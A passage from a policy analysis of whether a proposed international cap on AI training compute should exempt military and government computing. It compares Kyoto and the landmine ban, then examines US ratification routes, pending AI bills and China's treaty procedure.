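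The military provisions did not address the Senate's main complaints. In July 1997, before the conference, senators had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd–Hagel resolution opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for China, India or other developing countries, so it would have failed the second condition regardless of how it treated military fuel.

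The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Senators therefore never voted on whether the military provisions were good enough. The exemption did not end objections on military grounds. Inter Press Service reported that Congress's main argument concerned developing countries, but that a coalition of conservative lawmakers and former diplomats also said the treaty would hamstring American military operations around the world.

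### The gap in military emissions reporting

The Kyoto decision exempted some military activity from the emission limits but not from disclosure. Outsiders still cannot work out from governments' reports how much the world's armed forces emit. The separate figure for international fuel combines warships with container ships and airliners. National inventories often put other military fuel in a residual category, sometimes together with civilian uses, and governments can withhold figures they consider confidential. Developing countries, several of which have very large armies, had much lighter reporting duties under Kyoto.

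The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty that followed Kyoto, contains no military exemption. But the accounting guidelines still keep international fuel out of national totals, and governments do not have to publish a separate figure for military emissions.

In the best-known estimate, from 2022, two British groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, calculated that armed forces and their suppliers caused about 5.5% of global emissions, with a range of 3.3% to 7%. The range is wide because the groups had to extrapolate from a few countries' data. Their figure omits the effects of fighting, such as burning oil depots. *The US Military Has Long Stood in the Way of Climate Change* (2022), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, accuses the Pentagon of still obscuring emissions that exceed those of some developed countries.

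The Kyoto exemption is probably only part of the reason for this gap. Fuel figures can reveal how much an air force flies, so militaries would have wanted to hide them anyway, and the protocol never bound the United States. But a training cap could easily produce a similar gap. If governments could combine exempt military training and civilian work in one total, other states would not know how much training was exempt, so a declared allowance would need to be reported separately.

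### What the United States requested at Oslo

The landmine negotiations followed very different rules. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to agree on a ban by December 1997. They negotiated outside the Conference on Disarmament, where a single member could have blocked an agreement. The final talks took place in Oslo from 1 to 19 September 1997. Only two weeks before they began, the United States announced that it would take part fully, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report for a disarmament journal.

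The draft treaty banned all anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close. Before the talks, Arms Control Today reported that the United States would ask for an exception for Korea and a definition that spared some of its anti-tank systems. By the time the talks began, the United States had a package of five amendments and insisted that other governments accept all of them before it would sign, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group. The table compares four of the requests with the treaty the conference adopted.

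| American request | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Keep anti-personnel mines in Korea | no exception for any territory |
| Keep anti-tank systems that include anti-personnel mines | anti-tank mines allowed, the anti-personnel mines banned |
| Delay the obligations for up to nine years | four years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear minefields |
| Allow a state to withdraw if attacked | six months' notice, and no exit during an armed conflict |

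In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) defended the Korean request. He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived, and that the American minefields lay in marked areas without villages. The nine-year delay matched the Pentagon's target date of 2006 for replacing those mines, given in the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997).

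The dispute over anti-tank systems was about anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tries to move a mine. The treaty allows anti-tank mines to carry these devices. The American systems instead scattered small anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank mines. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) called these small mines anti-handling devices too, and Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' systems but not American ones.

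He had a point about their purpose, because both designs protect an anti-tank mine from enemy soldiers. But a separate anti-personnel mine can also kill someone who walks past without touching the anti-tank mine. American negotiators wanted the definition to cover any device "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator told Velin that this was like painting the word "dog" on the side of a cow. It was also unclear how near the device had to be.

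Clinton said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had modified their position three times. By the end he insisted on a transition period long enough to replace the mines, including those in Korea, and on protection for the anti-tank systems.

### Why the conference refused

Australia, Germany and Spain would support some of the American requests, and Japan also wanted states to be able to defer their obligations. Most governments, especially those of heavily mined countries, wanted an early ban without exceptions. African states, including Mozambique and Angola, made up about a third of the participants. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so the African group was large enough to block any concession. The South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, never needed to hold a vote, because the United States withdrew its proposals when it saw that it would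 lose.

Delegates also did not expect China or Russia to sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the treaty might have added only the United States. An exception for Korea could also have encouraged other requests. It would have made it harder to refuse Venezuela, which wanted to keep the right to use mines in "exceptional situations" that seriously threatened its security and territory.

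Axworthy said Canada had not been prepared to pay "any price" for an American signature, according to Salon (1997). But Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had telephoned Clinton late at night to discuss a compromise in which the United States would drop every request except a long delay. Campaigners and the governments most committed to the ban denounced the idea.

Eighty-nine countries adopted the treaty text without the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December. The treaty forbids reservations, so a government cannot join and then exempt itself from part of the ban. It took effect in 1999.

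### American policy and mine use after the refusal

Clinton responded by ordering the Pentagon to develop alternatives to anti-personnel mines. He wanted American forces to stop using the mines outside Korea by 2003, and planned to have replacements for Korea by 2006. In 2014, eight years after the Korea deadline, the Obama administration gave up the mines everywhere except Korea and promised to look for solutions that would let the United States join the treaty, according to DoD News (2014).

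Later presidents repeatedly reversed this policy. The first Trump administration cancelled it in January 2020, and the White House said the restrictions could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. President Biden restored the limits in 2022, when the United States still had about 3 million anti-personnel mines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*. His policy also banned transfers to other countries. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that his administration gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. Ukraine belongs to the treaty and had promised never to acquire them.

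The Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, removed the geographic limits again in December 2025. Its interim policy lets senior commanders authorise mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The policy still bans mines that could remain active indefinitely and requires each mine to destroy itself within 30 days. Ordnance experts have long warned that self-destructing mines often fail, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

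American forces have used mines much less than these policies allowed. They have not used anti-personnel mines widely since the Gulf War of 1991, and they last used them in 2002, in Afghanistan. In March 2026, photographs from a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show American anti-tank mines from Gator, an air-dropped system. CBS News could not verify the images for its report *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, and the American military declined to comment. The treaty does not ban anti-tank mines, but Gator can also scatter anti-personnel mines, so it is the kind of system American negotiators tried to protect at Oslo.

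It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this restraint. The ban made anti-personnel mines embarrassing even for governments outside it, but American forces have also fought few wars since 1991 that required holding a long front against a large army.

The treaty's wider record is better, but also hard to measure. Clinton said in 1997 that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year. Campaigners recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Clinton's figure was an estimate and the later one includes only recorded cases, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Both have also had long civil wars, which would have caused many casualties anyway.

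### Five European withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to the first withdrawals from the treaty. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reports that in March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because military threats to countries bordering Russia and its ally Belarus had "significantly increased". The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals in December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, followed early in 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February that year.

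Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now has 162 members. The 35 states outside it include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

The departing governments argued that the treaty restricted them but not their likely attacker. Saulius Skvernelis, the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, complained that no convention bound the enemy. Estonia's defence minister said in 2025 that his country had no immediate plans for mines. However, The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Finland had been cautious from the start, and as an observer at Oslo it had asked for much more time to destroy stockpiles.

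The treaty's exit rule gave these governments a reason to leave while they were still at peace. If a member is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not permit suspension.

The American proposal to let a state withdraw if attacked might have allowed Ukraine to leave the treaty legally. It would have helped Poland less, because Poland wants to build up a stockpile before any attack and the treaty bans stockpiles as well as use. Under a training cap, a government that feared attack would have a similar reason to leave early, to build a stronger model before a war began.

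### Differences from a training cap

The United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol despite its military exemption, and negotiators at Oslo concluded a mine ban treaty after refusing an exemption. Those outcomes are evidence against claims that a military exemption would be enough to win over Washington, or that no treaty is possible without one. They are much weaker evidence of what either decision caused. The Senate's objections to Kyoto concerned developing countries and economic cost, so senators might well have rejected the protocol even with the Pentagon's full blanket exemption. The United States might also have refused to sign the mine ban after winning concessions, since close observers told Velin that it was not ready to join.

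The mine ban could also achieve much of its purpose without the strongest military powers. If Mozambique clears its minefields, its farmers are safer whatever the United States does. A training cap meant to prevent loss of control would not protect its members in this way, because an American or Chinese model that escaped control could harm people in countries that had obeyed the treaty. Russia's absence weakened even the mine ban once Russia's neighbours began to fear an attack.

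Kyoto is a poor guide to how much damage a small exemption from a training cap would do. A climate treaty limits a country's total emissions, so leaving out the 0.8% from American military operations and training would have changed the American total by only 0.8%. A training cap limits each model separately, so a small share of the world's chips could be enough to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and an exemption for 0.8% of them would cover about 160,000. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they could exceed the strictest proposed ceiling in less than five hours.

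## Ratification politics in Washington

The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, so nobody knows how many senators its military provisions would have persuaded. The number of votes a training cap would need would depend on how the president tried to commit the country to it. The armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories could influence any of the available methods, though at different stages.

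### Treaties, statutes and executive agreements

| Route | Votes required | Best opportunity for defence interests |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | two-thirds of the senators present | persuading 34 senators to refuse or to demand conditions |
| Agreement approved by statute | majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | adding terms in committee or in the annual defence law |
| Executive agreement | none | objecting inside the administration before the president signs |

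The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. No party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so supporters of a cap would need votes from both parties. The Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties, but the Armed Services Committee can hold its own hearings with military chiefs and laboratory directors. Senators can also attach conditions, as they did to the chemical weapons treaty in 1997.

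The 2010 debate on New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons, shows how defence interests can use this leverage. The Obama administration planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote to senators in support of the plan. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against it.

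Senate approval would probably not be enough to bind AI companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress used such a law to let the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. Defence officials who failed to get an exemption into a treaty could therefore try again when Congress wrote the law.

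A president can also negotiate an agreement and ask both houses to approve it as ordinary legislation, which requires fewer senators than a treaty but involves more committees. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers. Senator Henry Jackson, a member of the Armed Services Committee, added to the approving resolution a request that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The two Armed Services committees also write a defence law every year, in which they could exempt government compute or bar the Pentagon from spending money to host inspectors.

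An executive agreement needs no vote, so most of the bargaining takes place inside the administration. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would see the text before the president signed it, and the public might never learn what they had removed. A later president could also easily abandon the agreement.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 would make it difficult to adopt a cap by executive agreement, because a president needs a treaty or further legislation before obliging the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Lawyers could dispute whether a trained model is an armament. An exemption for government compute would largely avoid that dispute, so a president who wants to bypass Congress has a legal reason to grant one.

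The president also has little authority to stop private companies from training models. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report large training runs. A ban would stretch that law much further. President Trump's June 2026 order created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

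A president acting alone could most easily impose a cap on federal agencies, because they already take his orders. But if he made that cap a binding promise to China, the 1961 law would apply. An executive agreement that exempted the agencies would mainly cover companies, which he has the least power to restrict. A legally binding cap would therefore almost certainly have to go through Congress in some form.

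### The administration's position in late 2026

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected a slowdown on 23 September, hours before Xi was due to arrive for a state visit. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Taken literally, this is an objection only to limits that China does not share, and a verified treaty binding both countries would answer it. But Stanley also said the Pentagon needed to focus on maintaining American dominance in AI, which an equal cap would threaten even if China complied fully.

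Trump made a broader objection at the UN General Assembly the day before. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race that America was winning, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that he also compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax, and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. None of these remarks concerned foreign inspectors in weapons laboratories or any other specifically military problem.

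His tone was less consistent in November, when he met Xi in Shenzhen and afterwards spoke of joint guardrails. At a Pacific summit there, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it" (VOA). He may be more willing to accept rules he negotiates with Xi than rules from an international body. If so, a two-country agreement would have a better chance than a UN treaty. But he has not publicly endorsed any limit on training.

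### The understanding on human control

American officials have described only one specific result from Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a narrower understanding between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

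Without a text, the scope is unclear. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision, but he also said that AI should not independently authorise major military operations, a narrower standard that would leave out most routine uses. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since a human could choose each target or just press a button to accept a machine's list.

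The understanding applies to how armed forces use AI, whereas a training cap applies to how developers make it. An army could train a model with 10^28 FLOP, ten times the loosest ceiling in the main proposals, and still comply with the understanding if an officer approved every strike. It could also violate the understanding with a small targeting program trained on one chip, by letting the program open fire on its own. Inspectors would need orders, software settings and records of who approved an attack to check human control, but to check a training cap they would need to know what the chips had computed, perhaps months before anyone used the model.

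Bessent said that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological lead, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Both governments can therefore accept human control without giving up any AI training, so their agreement on it is weak evidence that they would accept a training cap, with or without an exemption.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, takes the same approach to American forces. It covers uses such as nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and help with choosing targets for lethal attacks. Before the military used AI for one of these purposes, a very senior defence official would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would normally notify the two Armed Services committees 15 days in advance, or within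 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

Those duties begin with "operational deployment", which the bill defines to exclude testing and experiments in a controlled environment. The Pentagon could therefore train a model of any size before it needed approval. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, but referred a bill halting data-centre construction to the Commerce Committee. A training cap that covered both companies and the military would interest both committees, and their members might want very different things from it.

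### Whether "person or entity" includes the Pentagon

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a domestic version of the draft AI treaties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that the department would work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. The ban is based on what a model can do, so Congress would not have to set a FLOP threshold.

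*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. American courts often read such universal-sounding phrases as excluding the federal government.

In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a federal agency was not a "person" who could ask the Patent Office to reconsider a patent under a 2011 law. The Postal Service had made such a request after a company called Return Mail accused it of using the company's patented method for handling undeliverable mail. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion applied a long-standing presumption that "person" excludes the government unless a law's text or context shows that Congress meant to include it.

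The context can defeat that presumption. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose telephone messages without permission applied to federal agents. The justices reasoned that the presumption mainly protects established powers of government and prevents absurd results, such as applying a speed limit to a police officer chasing a criminal. Supporters of the AI ban could argue that a superintelligent model is equally dangerous whoever builds it. The Pentagon could reply that national defence is as established as any government power.

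The word "entity" makes the question harder, because *Return Mail* did not interpret it. Congress sometimes uses the word for public bodies. The 1998 chemical weapons law mentions "a department, agency, or other entity of the United States", and Sanders's own data-centre bill refers to "government entities". But in the summary of the superintelligence ban, entities face a "corporate death penalty", while people face up to 20 years in prison. Scripps News reports that companies could lose a federal charter and have to surrender their technology to the government to be destroyed. A federal agency has no corporate charter to lose, which suggests the sponsors were thinking of companies.

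A court would probably hesitate to apply the ban to the Pentagon based on this wording alone, though a judge might give more weight to the bill's purpose. Naming federal agencies in the definition would settle the question.

Private contractors run most national laboratories, which puts the laboratories in a different position from the agencies that own them. Triad National Security, for example, operates Los Alamos, and most of the scientists there work for the company rather than the federal government. "Person or entity" plainly includes such a company, although it could argue that it was only carrying out the government's instructions. The ban could therefore apply to a warhead laboratory but not to the National Security Agency, whose own staff could train the same model.

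Another part of the bill would conflict directly with that laboratory's work. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including an ability to help design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos might want a model with that ability for government use, though it would be an obvious danger in a terrorist's hands.

Congress has explicitly addressed this conflict for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any "person" to make an atomic weapon and defines the word to include most government agencies. A separate section authorises the government's own weapons programme. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their proposed AI ban with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If Congress also copied the Act's treatment of government agencies, the ban would apply to most agencies but let one build superintelligence.

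If the United States accepted a treaty cap that bound its armed forces, and Congress implemented it through a law addressed only to "persons", an American court might have no way to stop the Pentagon from exceeding the cap. The government would still owe compliance to other countries.

### Government systems in other AI bills

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment, among other things. It contains no express exception for defence. Because it prohibits the construction itself, without mentioning a "person", *Return Mail* would help the Pentagon less here. Government lawyers could still argue that Congress must use clear words to restrict the armed forces.

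The bill's definition of an AI data centre could include a machine that trains no AI. A site qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses certain kinds of liquid cooling or supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, which simulates nuclear explosions, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling. On a literal reading, the laboratory could keep running it but not upgrade it. The Energy Department could not build Solstice, which would draw 200 megawatts, during the moratorium.

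The Energy Secretary would have to publish the energy use of every AI data centre quarterly, and could inspect the sites. At a weapons laboratory, the secretary would be inspecting the Energy Department's own machines and publishing facts that the department might prefer to classify. The reports would also have to certify that each centre had received no federal subsidy, which makes little sense for a federal laboratory and suggests that Sanders wrote the bill with private companies in mind. The bill's omission of defence may therefore be an oversight, which the Armed Services committees would quickly correct if the bill began to advance.

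The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to the EU's AI Act. It would make companies publish safety plans and accept independent audits, but would not stop them from training large models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later refinement, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

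Suppose the Pentagon used a company's model to plan a cyberattack that might cause a billion dollars of damage. If the operation was lawful, the company would not have to count that danger in its risk assessment. But if the model escaped the company's control before the Pentagon received it, the exclusion would probably not apply. The wording therefore protects the government's use of a model more clearly than it protects the model's training.

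The draft also defines developers by annual revenue. The main duties fall on organisations with more than $500 million, and some lighter ones on those with more than $50 million. An intelligence agency funded by Congress has no revenue in the ordinary sense, but a laboratory contractor might, since the company that runs Sandia receives billions of dollars a year from the Energy Department. If that money counted as revenue, the draft could cover a large training run at Sandia but not an identical one by federal staff elsewhere.

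Under the draft, a company that supplied the Pentagon could remove information from its public reports to protect national security, as long as it described and justified what it had removed and kept the original for five years. This resembles managed access, because the company could withhold sensitive details but would still have to report. A similar rule in a treaty would need someone outside the company, and probably outside its government, to check the removed information.

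Obernolte and Trahan are also behind the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. The official title in the U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The Frontier Act* refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A secret model trained and used inside one agency fits that phrase awkwardly, though a law's title does not determine whom it binds.

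The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News. If that duty extended to copies on classified networks, a company could shut down a model during a military operation. The Pentagon defended its action against Anthropic partly by arguing that a vendor might interfere with military systems, so it would have strong reasons to seek an exception or demand control of the shutdown mechanism.

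The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar any "person" from deploying an advanced AI system in commerce without providing information for a federal evaluation programme. The word "person" would probably exclude federal agencies under the Supreme Court's *Return Mail* decision. The Energy Department, which trains its own models and runs the weapons laboratories, would manage the programme.

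MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes approvingly that the bill also allows nationalisation as one option for preventing or managing superintelligence. If the government took over the leading companies, their clusters would become government compute, and an exemption that looked small when negotiators wrote it would cover the largest training runs in the country.

The table applies five of the bills to a secret training run by an agency's own employees.

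| Bill | Probable effect on the run |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | uncertain, because "entity" may not include an agency |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | none on the run, but the agency might be unable to build or upgrade the machine |
| Great American AI Act draft | little or none, because the agency has no commercial revenue |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | none, because it concerns deployment by a "person" in commerce |
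| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | none until the military uses the model in an operation |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, because Republicans controlled both houses and had struggled to agree on much milder rules. These texts are therefore better evidence of how American legislators write about government systems than of what the country will adopt. Most were written to restrain companies, and several barely cover cases where the state is the developer.

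### The case for an exemption as the price of consent

Supporters of an exemption can point out that 34 senators are enough to block a treaty. Many senators would not feel able to judge a technical claim about training compute, so they would ask the people responsible for the country's defence. If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors testified that a cap endangered the country, a doubtful senator would have an easy reason to vote no. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 even though the administration had won over the laboratory directors. A president would start from a worse position if the directors opposed the cap.

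The administration could also stop a cap before it reached the Senate. Stanley wants the Pentagon to keep pushing for an AI lead, and Trump describes AI as a race. Officials with those views would probably be more willing to negotiate if the first draft exempted government and military computers. Even with that gap, an agreement would restrict the private companies that train most of the strongest models.

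The record supports this argument most strongly on inspections. In the chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards agreements, Congress protected secret sites from foreign inspectors, but it did not demand a right to make chemical weapons.

Senators with the same concern might accept a cap on the Pentagon's own training if no Chinese official could examine the training data. Others would still object that the United States would obey the cap and China would cheat. An exemption from inspection would strengthen that objection, because China could also turn inspectors away.

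### Why an exemption might not win over opponents

The public objections from Trump and his allies mostly concern economic growth, international control and China. Exempting the Pentagon would address none of them. A cap on companies would still slow what Trump calls the source of America's lead, and an international body would still enforce it. The Senate's main objections to a climate treaty, in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, also did not concern the armed forces.

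An exemption limited to government computers would do little for the Pentagon, which relies mostly on commercial models, but one that also covered its contractors could free nearly every large American developer from the cap.

An exemption could also alarm the senators who distrust China most. Beijing would have little reason to sign an agreement that exempted American military computers but not Chinese ones, so the exemption would have to cover both. China's policy of military-civil fusion could then let it move civilian researchers and chips into military programmes. The United States would have restrained the commercial sector, in which it leads, and left China's army free to catch up in secret. A senator who feared this would consider a cap that bound both armies safer than one that exempted both, provided inspectors could verify it.

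American politicians who want a deal usually ask for verification. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, although he did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. Roll Call also reports that Casar said some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. Exempting rivals' militaries would strengthen this objection.

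A broad exemption could also lose votes from senators who want stricter limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to ban superintelligence and says this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. Senators who share her fear of losing control of AI might not support a treaty that let the Pentagon build what it forbade to everyone else. Nobody has polled senators on this, but an exemption that gained five votes from hawks and lost six from supporters of a complete ban would leave the treaty further from the two-thirds it needs.

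Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with no military exemption. It let Soviet inspectors live in Utah and watch the gate of a factory that had made parts for the American missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

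The comparison makes a training cap look easier to ratify than it is, because an inspector can recognise a missile much more easily than a forbidden training run, and the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. But Reagan was a conservative who had built up the armed forces and argued for the treaty himself, which reassured many senators who might have distrusted the same text from a Democrat. Trump could probably reassure senators about an AI agreement with Xi in a similar way. As long as he opposes limits on AI development, though, exempting the Pentagon is unlikely to win enough votes for ratification.

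## Ratification politics in Beijing

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which votes on treaties, almost never rejects a proposal from the leadership, so a Chinese president could ratify a training cap without having to win over two-thirds of a divided senate, as a US president would. Party and military bodies that publish very little about their discussions would in effect decide beforehand whether the cap covered the armed forces.

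### How China concludes a treaty

The National People's Congress' treaty procedure law (1990) sets out the formal steps. The Foreign Ministry, or another ministry working with it, drafts China's version of a treaty and submits it to the State Council, the cabinet under the premier. The State Council decides whether to negotiate and sign. If the talks produce major changes, the negotiators must take the revised draft back to the State Council.

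After signature, the State Council sends important treaties to the legislature's Standing Committee, which acts for the full body between its yearly sessions. The president then ratifies the treaty in line with the committee's decision. A cap would need the committee's approval if it conflicted with existing Chinese law or if the parties agreed to require ratification. Withdrawal follows the same procedure, so leaving a cap would be legally no harder than joining one.

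The Communist Party has a say before any of these votes. Rules in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests, including security, to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). The Central Committee has more than 200 members and usually meets about once a year, so a much smaller group around Xi Jinping probably makes the decision.

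| Body | Role in a treaty | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | drafts China's text and manages the process | public statements |
| State Council | approves the draft and reviews the signed treaty | the decision, but seldom the debate |
| Party Central Committee | receives a report on treaties that touch vital interests | almost nothing |
| Central Military Commission | none in the treaty procedure law | almost nothing |
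| Standing Committee | decides on ratification | the decision and the treaty's text |

The nuclear test ban shows how little outsiders can learn about ratification in Beijing. China signed the treaty 30 years ago but has never ratified it, yet an annex to the latest arms-control white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), lists it among the treaties China has "joined". The military may be blocking ratification, or the leadership may be waiting for the United States to ratify first.

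Excluding defence from a cap could also affect whether the cap applies in Hong Kong and Macao. According to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), the State Council notifies the two territories that a treaty involving defence will apply to them, but for multilateral treaties in general it first asks for their comments. A cap that left out defence might therefore not extend automatically to Hong Kong's data centres, and negotiators would do well to name both territories in the text.

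### The Central Military Commission's control of military matters

Xi, who also heads the Party and the state, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The commission does not appear in the treaty procedure law. The Foreign Relations Law, translated in China Briefing's *New China Foreign Relations Law* (2023), gives the State Council the power to conclude treaties and the commission the task of conducting military exchanges and cooperation with other countries.

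The Central Military Commission controls much of what a military training cap would regulate. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), it decides which weapons and equipment the armed forces have and plans the development of that equipment. It runs defence research with the State Council, and it can issue military regulations and put proposals directly to the legislature.

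Two Chinese statutes leave it to the Central Military Commission to write separate rules for protecting military information. Article 54 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, does this for military data, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 does it for military networks. China has so far regulated AI through a series of narrower measures. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a secret military model would fall outside them even without a military exemption.

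None of these laws requires the commission's consent to a treaty, but a cap covering the armed forces would probably need it in practice. The commission's rules protect the training records that inspectors might request from a military cluster. The State Council could sign the treaty, but it does not command the army and so could not order it to admit inspectors.

Entering the building would raise a similar problem. The State Council and the commission have jointly issued regulations to protect important military facilities, research and production, according to Chinascope, a website that translates and summarises Chinese news. The regulations provide for protected zones, and offenders may face criminal charges or punishment for espionage. A foreign inspector would want a written exception before photographing a protected data centre, and the commission would probably have to help write it.

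Xi could settle these matters himself, because the defence law gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for its work. Generals would therefore influence a cap mostly by advising him. No group in Beijing has a public veto comparable to the US Senate's. An American delegation would still need to find out whether the Chinese diplomats could speak for the commission. The Defence Ministry's presence would not settle that question, because the ministry represents the armed forces abroad but does not command them.

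### Military-civil fusion and the line between clusters

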